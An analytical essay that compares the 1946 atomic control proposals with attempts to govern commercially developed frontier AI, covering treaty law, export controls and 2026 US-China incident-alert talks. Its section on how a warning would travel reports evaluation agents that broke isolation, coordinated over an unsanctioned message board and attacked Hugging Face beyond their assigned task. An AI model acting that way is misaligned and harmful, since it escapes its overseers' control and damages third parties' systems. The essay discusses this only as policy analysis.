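# How commercial AI development, unlike the secret atomic bomb program, affects the prospects for international control

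## The atomic monopoly and the idea of turning a lead into controls

International control of a technology means that states agree to limit it and accept some common supervision. They have seldom done this for anything they expect to need in a war. In theory, the country that is ahead can make agreement easier by offering to share its advantage, or give it up, if everyone else accepts the same rules. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Several writers now suggest that a country or alliance with the best artificial intelligence should try something similar. But the US government owned the bomb, the plants that made it and the secrets behind it, while the most advanced AI is developed by competing companies that sell access to it and want customers abroad.

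A technological lead is how far one country's or company's best systems are ahead of everyone else's. Analysts usually measure it in the months or years a rival would need to catch up. An international regime is a set of rules, and usually an institution, through which states jointly limit or supervise a technology. The best-known one rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have renounced the bomb and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civil nuclear sites. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers reserve the term for models that could severely endanger public safety, as Hatz (2025) does in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

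### Who owned the bomb

The US government funded and directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the bomb, under an army general, Leslie Groves. Private firms did much of the industrial work. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Tennessee Eastman ran the plant that separated uranium isotopes with magnets, and Union Carbide ran the one that separated them by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers. The government owned these plants and the material they produced, and the companies could not sell any of it.

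After the war, Congress wrote this arrangement into law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission became the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, except research equipment too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Companies could still run the plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. The Commission also took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, with compensation for previous owners. Private parties could still mine uranium ore, but no one could transfer it without a licence.

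Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, and revoked the existing ones with compensation. It created a category called "restricted data," which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power, except what the Commission chose to release. Because the definition depended only on subject matter, it covered information from private laboratories as well as government ones. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

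Two provisions of the Act dealt with future international control. American officials could not exchange information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective and enforceable international safeguards existed. Any treaty the Senate approved would override any conflicting part of the Act. A president with the Senate's approval could therefore legally have transferred the whole enterprise to an international body without having to buy out any shareholders.

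### A single owner for the whole world

The United States had already made its offer to the Soviet Union by the time the Act passed. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes had asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what the United States should propose to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Acheson's committee gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency, was the chair. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, and executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. After seven weeks of nearly full-time work, the consultants delivered their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal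 report.

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. Nations would promise not to build bombs, and inspectors would check that they didn't. All five concluded that this could not provide security. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would be watching lawful work and trying to guess its purpose. By one estimate, a single gas-diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch individual people as well as the meters. They would also pry into industrial secrets, which the consultants expected Americans to resent as much as anyone. Few good scientists would want the job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

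So the consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous part of the industry. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting uranium, turning it into enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would mine and refine the ore, own the stockpiles, run the separation plants and the large reactors, and conduct the research on explosives. States and companies would keep everything else, under licence and light supervision, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought very hard to turn into a weapon. They reckoned that if atomic power grew into a large industry, about half of it could stay open to competition.

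The scheme made checking simple. If only the Authority may mine uranium, then anybody else's uranium mine is a violation, and no inspector has to ask what the ore is for. This worked because every bomb or reactor needed uranium, and the consultants admitted that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron would do. The scheme also depended on denaturing the fuel, which cannot be done in the way the report supposed, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

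Barnard and colleagues also planned for the possibility that the scheme would collapse. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations so that, if governments seized those on their own soil, none would gain a decisive advantage.

The transition was the least developed part of the plan. The United States would give the Authority its knowledge in stages, starting with what diplomats needed to judge the proposal, then most of the remaining science, then industrial know-how, and finally the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. But neither the consultants nor the committee set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. They left that to a later American decision, "in the light of all the facts of the world situation".

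### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan, so he rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had met "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

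Three of his changes were important. He insisted on swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and on removing the great powers' Security Council veto over atomic matters. He put a survey of Soviet resources at the start of the process. He also returned most mining and refining to private industry, leaving the Authority to own or manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security. Zaidi and Dafoe think he may have made the changes partly to preserve the autonomy of private firms in the nuclear industry. If so, commercial interests had some influence on the American position even while the state owned every production plant.

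Baruch made the veto his main issue, which several of his American critics considered a mistake. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including with war, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. The survey mattered more, because the United States knew little about Soviet scientists' progress or the Soviet uranium supply. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared these two unknowns to the only two cards in the Soviet hand, and complained that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the arrangement as a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what it wanted in the early stages and then walk away, having given up very little.

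Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would ban making and using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The Security Council, with its veto intact, would oversee the agreement, and each state would punish violations under its own law. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it could not accept this plan, and historians doubt that Moscow expected it to.

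Soviet objections to the American plan were partly propaganda, but some had a real basis. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control. Inspectors and surveyors would also learn where the Soviet plants and mines were, and that information could be used to target a preventive strike. Such a strike had real support among American generals and columnists at the time. Western states and their allies also dominated the United Nations. The physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in practice be an American one.

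In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and because no scheme could work without the Soviets, diplomats understood the abstentions as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Ten years later, the United States and the Soviet Union together held more than 10,000 warheads.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would probably not have saved the plan. Part of the problem was the structure of the bargain. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and because only one side had bombs, any order of steps would have left someone vulnerable before the process was complete.

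Neither government was also much interested in a deal. American forces were shrinking, and many officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet advance into Europe. Others expected the monopoly to last. Groves believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need a revolution in extraction methods to use what it had. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that much less historical research supports the Soviet half of this account than the American half.

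A RAND team led by Benjamin Boudreaux emphasises a different factor in a 2025 study of nuclear history. According to Hatz's summary, they conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in keeping the bomb from everyone else.

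The two accounts are compatible, and in both the lead is part of the problem, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to turn a lead into controls. The lead gave the United States something to offer, but it also made the offer look like a trap and persuaded many Americans that they did not need to make one. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal conventional and nuclear strength between the two sides among the few changes that might have made agreement possible. Still, inequality cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the world signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it lets five states keep their nuclear weapons.

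Truman's government owned everything that Baruch offered, but the plan still failed, and more complete ownership would not have removed any of the causes above. Ownership also did not make the government agree on what to do with the technology. Groves tried to get his own choice of experts appointed in place of Lilienthal's board, and the State Department later did much the same to Baruch. Congress fought over the Atomic Energy Act while the diplomacy was under way, and the scientists who cared most about international control spent much of 1946 lobbying over that domestic bill.

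### What a comparison with AI can prove

Some writers on AI have revived the idea of turning a lead into controls. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for using a lead in advanced technology to build security arrangements that rivals can verify and accept. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that an "entente" of democracies secure a lead and then offer others a share of the benefits in return for their support. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", from the same year, also ties shared benefits to common restrictions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for an international body that would give underserved countries access to frontier models.

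Critics reply that the technologies are too different. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies are driving AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, follow Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison in warning that firms competing for first place may undervalue national interests. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. If so, there is no single threshold that a treaty could stop countries from crossing. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that the right model depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit systems that pose serious risks of broad harm,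 take large resources to acquire and use, and depend on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that poses little risk, Vermeer suggests the internet as a better model.

Hatz's own answer comes from a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that few of them depend on the two technologies being alike. Some use nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, to describe more exactly how AI differs. Others look for mistakes to avoid, and others show that governments once took very radical proposals seriously and might do so again. On this reading, a difference between the cases can itself be informative. If a nuclear arrangement worked because uranium is scarce and traceable, there is reason to doubt that a copy of it would work for software.

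This defence is sound, but only as a defence of the method. Hatz selected works that explicitly derive recommendations from nuclear cases, and such a sample can show what people do with the comparison but not how often it misleads them.

The events of 1946 refute the general claim that owning a technology enables a state to turn its lead into controls, since one counterexample is enough. They do not show whether private companies would have done better or worse. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole episode as a single observation and advise readers to study how people reasoned and reacted along the way, and to put less weight on the outcome. Much besides ownership has also changed. In 1946 the world had just come out of a catastrophic war and had seen two cities destroyed, which made the danger plain in a way that nothing has yet done for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the great powers of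 that time had more sharply opposed interests than those of today. Any of these differences could lead to success or failure with AI.

Six conditions have to hold for a lead to become an international regime, and they apply to AI as well as to the bomb. Nobody in 1946 listed them in this form, but each corresponds to something that the consultants, Baruch or the Soviet delegation argued about.

1. The holder of the lead can bargain with it. Negotiators must be able to deliver what they offer, whether that is plants, knowledge or a promise to stop. Truman could do so if the Senate agreed.

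2. Inspectors can tell dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Uranium gave the consultants a place to draw the line, although they warned that the line would move as the technology changed and that the Authority would have to keep redrawing it.

3. The lead does not leak away first. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies and from a published American account of the project, took five.

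4. The holder can afford restraint. A government that stops making its best weapon, or a company that holds back its best product, has to be able to bear the loss while its rivals decide whether to follow.

5. Others can check compliance at a tolerable cost. The cost includes whatever the inspected party has to reveal, which for the Soviet Union in 1946 meant the location of its mines and plants.

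6. Outsiders gain by joining. Those who are behind must prefer the regime to catching up on their own. In 1946 the main benefit on offer, apart from safety, was a share in atomic power, and no country had yet built a commercial atomic power station.

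## Who can bargain when companies hold the lead

When Baruch addressed the UN commission in June 1946, his government had three things that an American AI negotiator today would have to get from different people. It possessed the bombs and the plants, so it could hand them over or shut them down. Its staff and contractors knew what the weapon could do, so it could judge what its offer was worth and what it would be giving up. The president, with the Senate's consent, had the authority to promise limits that would bind everyone in the country.

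In the United States, companies hold the frontier AI models and most of the knowledge about them, while the federal government has the authority to make treaties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta keep the weights of their best closed models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) on servers they own or rent. Their employees see what a new model can do before outsiders do, and officials see what the companies choose to show them or must disclose by law. But no company can sign a treaty. Neither can California, where most of these companies have their headquarters, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties and allows them other agreements with foreign powers only if Congress consents. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, can halt his own company's training runs but not those of Google or a Chinese company. President Trump can promise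 China that American companies will halt theirs, but he would need a law to make them do so.

In China the leading developers, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are also companies, but the state has more ways to direct them. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The 1% "golden shares" that state-backed investors hold in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba bring influence far beyond their size. Officials can also intervene directly, as they did in November 2020 when they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start.

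This gives Beijing more control over its companies than Washington has over its own, but it doesn't give officials an engineer's knowledge of the models. China is arguably worse placed than the United States to control who has its models, because many of its best ones are open-weight. Anyone can download them, and neither the developer nor the Communist Party can recall copies already made. A Chinese negotiator could therefore promise to restrict only future models.

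### Treaties for private activity

Treaties bind states, and each state must then bind its own companies. Governments agreed on how to do this for space in the 1960s, after a dispute similar to the present one. The Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space. The United States objected because AT&T had just paid for the Telstar communications satellite and Congress was setting up a private company to run others like it. The two sides compromised by allowing private companies to operate in space and making governments responsible for what those companies did there.

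Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains that bargain. States bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out, and private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The treaty does not bind companies directly, so each government has to write its own licensing law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio frequencies, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth.

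In 2018, a start-up called Swarm Technologies launched four satellites, each smaller than a paperback book, on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. The FCC refused because tracking stations might not be able to follow objects that small and other satellites could hit them. Swarm later paid $900,000 to settle the case. The United States found and punished its own company, as a state that takes Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty seriously should, but only after the satellites were in orbit.

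Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for private activity in space, even when they don't own it. This precedent removes the legal objection to regulating private AI through a treaty. Supervising AI would be harder in practice, because a rocket launch is loud, needs a launch site and can be seen from other countries, while a training run takes place inside a data centre that may be doing many other things. Article VI also doesn't define adequate supervision. For decades after the treaty took effect in 1967, no US agency had a clear mandate to license newer activities in space, such as repairing satellites or mining asteroids.

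In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations do not become enforceable domestic law until Congress passes a statute, even if the president orders compliance. An AI treaty that required companies to run certain tests or stop at certain points would almost certainly fall into this category. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the treaty. Majorities in both houses would then have to pass legislation to put it into effect, unless existing laws already gave the president enough power to do so.

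### What existing American law can compel

Export controls are the US government's strongest existing power. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require a licence to export chips, software or technical data. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration applied this power to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that few if any models had then reached. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, but has kept using the same powers over chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent remotely in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

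These export controls can stop an American company from sending something abroad, but they can't make it test a model, report an accident or stop training a system for American customers. They mostly exempt published material, and the 2025 rule explicitly left out open-weight models. Even so, they are the only large asset in the AI competition that the US government can trade away on its own authority.

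The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president some power over domestic companies. It lets the president make them fill government orders first when national defence requires it, and lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used the information power in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to report large training runs, along with their security measures and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force a company to supply a product it does not already make, such as a model with its safeguards removed. Congress wrote the Act to increase production, so a president who used it to limit production would have a weak legal case. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

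Through procurement, a government can bind only companies that want its business. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts certain tests or terms, but the developer can decline and sell to private customers such as banks instead.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) that gave government scientists access to new models before and after release. The government learned more about the models but gained no new authority over them, because the agreements were voluntary. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and the White House, but the agreements don't let them stop a release.

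A new licensing law could do what Article VI requires of a state. Congress could require a licence to train or release a model above some level of capability, make companies report serious incidents, and let an agency suspend a release. Congress went much further in the 1946 Act, which established government ownership. A licensing law would face challenges that the 1946 Act never did, including the argument that publishing weights or code is protected speech. It would also need an agency whose staff understood the models well enough to say no to the people who built them. It would reach foreign developers only if they wanted American customers.

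### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic had a public fight over who sets limits on military use of AI. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. The contract terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. His department said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, but it objected to a vendor having any say in the matter.

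In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. If it refused, he might declare it a risk to the military supply chain, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model on his terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as indispensable. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

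Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation based on a different statute. After the two rulings, Anthropic was shut out of Defense Department contracts but could work with the rest of the government while both cases were undecided.

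The company could refuse a government customer because it possessed the model, and the government did not take the weights or force the company to retrain the model. In 1946, by contrast, DuPont could not have attached conditions to the plutonium it made at Hanford. But the AI company's refusal had limited effect, because a company can't withhold the technology while its competitors are selling it, and another company could supply something similar within hours.

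The dispute also shows that the US government is willing to use harsh measures against AI companies, in this case to remove limits.

### Two companies ask for rules

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council met at France's request to discuss AI, and heard from Altman and Amodei. Both said that AI could endanger all of humanity. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the council (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Amodei's proposal, in which countries would begin with small agreements that none of them could object to, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would next build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global system of alerts. Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models, and Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

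The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies were admitting that they could not be left to prevent a disaster themselves, and promised to put common safety standards at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The French foreign minister compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about losing control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models.

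On 23 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next morning, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He also said that this was China's position. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that people must keep AI under human control.

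The people who possess AI technology asked for international limits, but the government with the authority to negotiate them refused. In 1946, the government itself offered international control of atomic energy, and the firms that ran its atomic plants had no standing to make such an offer.

Altman and Amodei risked little by asking for rules that their own government was certain to refuse, and neither offered to give up a model or a training run. Roytburg notes that a few rich companies can most easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the council that the bigger danger was a handful of companies and countries controlling AI. Others in the American industry, including Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, did not support Altman and Amodei's position, so the companies have no single position for a government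 to adopt, even if it wanted to. Still, some of what the two men asked for would have had drawbacks for their own companies, since shared incident reports would expose their mistakes to regulators, customers and rivals.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

Three days before the Security Council met, the US had privately proposed one of these measures to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion, although loosening those controls was one of Xi's main requests that week.

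Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC he wanted protocols covering agents that slip out of control, as well as hackers and other non-state groups. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the meeting had included a first dialogue on AI, held within the existing trade talks, led by He and Bessent, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The two presidents then met, and their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

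Late on Friday, 25 September, the White House published a list of results that did include AI. The two governments would hold a regular dialogue, with the next session by November, and have a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next day, the Chinese government issued almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

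The November session was supposed to fill in these details. Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods there for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later there was still no public word on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

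Bessent announced a military commitment on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's account of his remarks contains nothing about the incident channel. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which appeared on 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the November dialogue as upcoming. Abiri thinks that notification is a good first step but only works after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should move on to what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

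The military promise extends one that President Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is vague, since a human who approves a list of targets in ten seconds also counts as "involved", and nobody has proposed a way to check it. But it was the easiest kind of AI promise for the two leaders to make, because it concerns their own armed forces and neither had to consult a company or pass a law. It also contrasts with the Anthropic dispute nine months earlier, when the administration punished a supplier for insisting on a similar but stricter limit. The government evidently objected much less to the limit itself than to having a company impose it.

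### How a warning would travel

Even an incident channel, which seems a modest request, depends on a chain of several parties passing on each warning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. If the target had been a Chinese hospital network, a warning through an incident channel would have depended on such a chain.

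The evidence would first appear in OpenAI's logs. Somebody at the company would have to notice it, work out that the agents were doing something nobody had asked for, and decide to tell the government. Bessent thinks the company's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and that the labs must answer for what they build and can slow down whenever they like. Holding labs liable is reasonable, but it gives a company a reason to consult its lawyers before telling the government. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, the Los Angeles Times reported, and any frank early notice to a government could become evidence in such a case.

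California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no channel to the Chinese government, and 15 days is far too long for a fast-moving cyberattack. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to a Chinese outlet that the state could go first in building trust and rules with China while Washington moves slowly. California can get more information from its companies through such laws, but it would need Congress's consent to make a binding agreement with China.

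Employees or outside evaluators might raise the alarm if management does not, but the company also has a good deal of control over them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

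Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and nobody has shown that OpenAI hid an incident. But in both accounts, the company decides what its staff may tell an evaluator and can dismiss those it believes have overstepped. An official who relied on METR for early warning would therefore depend on what OpenAI permits METR to know. A law that protected employees who reported directly to the government would change this, at least on paper.

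Next, an American official has to decide whether to pass the warning on, which requires a threshold for what counts as serious. A British research group, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had counted 1,664 incidents of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, with 306 in July alone, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September talks. Nobody would send a diplomatic alert for every incident, but if each side chooses its own threshold, each can stay silent about whatever embarrasses it. Huxiu identifies who sets the threshold as the main unsettled question, with China insisting that neither side should do so alone. The official also has to weigh what the warning would reveal. A useful warning about a rogue cyber agent would explain which weaknesses it exploits, and American intelligence agencies might be exploiting some of them too.

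Someone in Beijing then has to receive the warning. Bessent speaks for the American side, but Huxiu found no Chinese body clearly in charge of the hotline. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet, its spokeswoman told him to ask "the competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. A trade negotiator would be an odd contact for an urgent warning about malicious software. China's firmer authority over its companies doesn't help if no office is responsible for receiving such warnings.

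Finally, the recipient has to believe the warning and act on it. Chinese officials might think an honest warning about a runaway American AI agent is a cover story for an American attack. They might also not answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries had had a direct telephone link for years.

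The Chinese commentary in Wallstreetcn sensibly listed what an agreement needs: a shared definition of a major risk, the events each side must report, a deadline for reporting them, the information to include, and some consequence for not reporting. It added that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. By this standard, the two governments had agreed in September on little more than the need for a channel.

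Some dangerous incidents would happen entirely outside AI companies. In the spring of 2026, American special forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an intelligence report, written with an AI chatbot, said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. A senior analyst reread the report at the last moment and found it baseless. CNN revealed this on 18 September, two days before Bessent made his proposal. Huxiu suggests that the disclosure led to the proposal, but only the dates support this, and neither government has confirmed it. The US military had all the relevant facts about the incident, while the company that made the chatbot may not have known that anything had happened.

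### Ownership or will

The government's choices determined the outcome in each of three cases in September 2026, which counts against the view that international control of AI is hard because private companies own the technology. Two chief executives whose companies have some of the most advanced models asked for rules, and the government turned them down. Three days earlier, the same government had proposed an incident channel to China, which it could do without buying shares in any AI company. It also left chip controls, over which it has full authority, out of the bargain.

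The nuclear record also suggests that state ownership alone does not lead governments to share information about accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Government ownership of the weapons made the agreement simple to carry out, but both governments had owned them for more than twenty years before they agreed to it. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet state owned the plant, employed its staff and had full authority over it. It still told its neighbours nothing for two days, until instruments at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout. That September, countries signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Ownership had not changed, but governments had seen the consequences of not reporting an accident.

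A good reply to this is that a government's will depends partly on who owns the technology. Trump opposes slowing AI down because he wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Their success has become a national goal in itself, and companies that dislike regulation can lobby for that view in a way that the managers of Hanford could not. If so, private ownership is an obstacle after all, though a political rather than a legal one. The evidence for this is mixed, however. Groves and others in 1946 also wanted to keep an American lead, even though they had no shareholders, which suggests that governments become attached to a lead whoever owns it.

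A better argument for the importance of ownership is that a government that decides to accept limits will find them harder to carry out if companies own the technology. Suppose Trump had told Xi on 24 September that he was ready to limit the most dangerous models. His officials would have had to ask the companies what they had, work out whether the answers were complete, and find or pass a law to enforce the limits, whereas Truman's could have started by counting what was in their own warehouses. Biden's 2023 order suggests that the government can get the information without owning the companies, since it used an existing statute to demand reports from private developers. But Trump cancelled that order with a signature. A foreign government that remembers this will want to see American limits in an act of Congress before it gives up anything in return.

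## Separating dangerous uses from ordinary ones

A law or treaty to limit AI has to define what it covers in a way that lets inspectors recognise it. In 1946 the consultants could build their plan around uranium because it has few uses, but a single AI model can write advertising copy and help plan an air strike without being altered. Treaties cannot control some parts of AI, but other parts are more like nuclear technology than many analysts allow when they conclude that no treaty can control AI.

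### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

A dual-use technology has both military and civilian applications. Almost everything qualifies, including trucks, radar and fertiliser. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, such as electricity. Economists mostly follow the definition in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). Under that definition, many industries use the technology as an input, it has a lot of room to improve, and each improvement makes research in those industries more productive. AI fits this definition well.

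Nuclear technology is dual-use but not general-purpose. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) lists three things that people make with it (electricity, explosives and radioisotopes), a list it says has not grown in seventy years. The historical examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include the steam engine, semiconductors and the internet, but not the nuclear reactor. The economist Vernon Ruttan disagrees, and includes "nuclear energy and electric power" among five general-purpose technologies that owe much to military research. Electric power is general-purpose, but a factory runs just as well on electricity from a dam, so the reactor is only one way of making a general-purpose product.

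Inspecting AI raises a different problem from inspecting nuclear technology. An inspector at an enrichment plant can't easily tell whether the uranium is for reactors or weapons, because nuclear technology is dual-use. AI is general-purpose, so a single data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an intelligence agency, and an inspector there might see private information belonging to all three.

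### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

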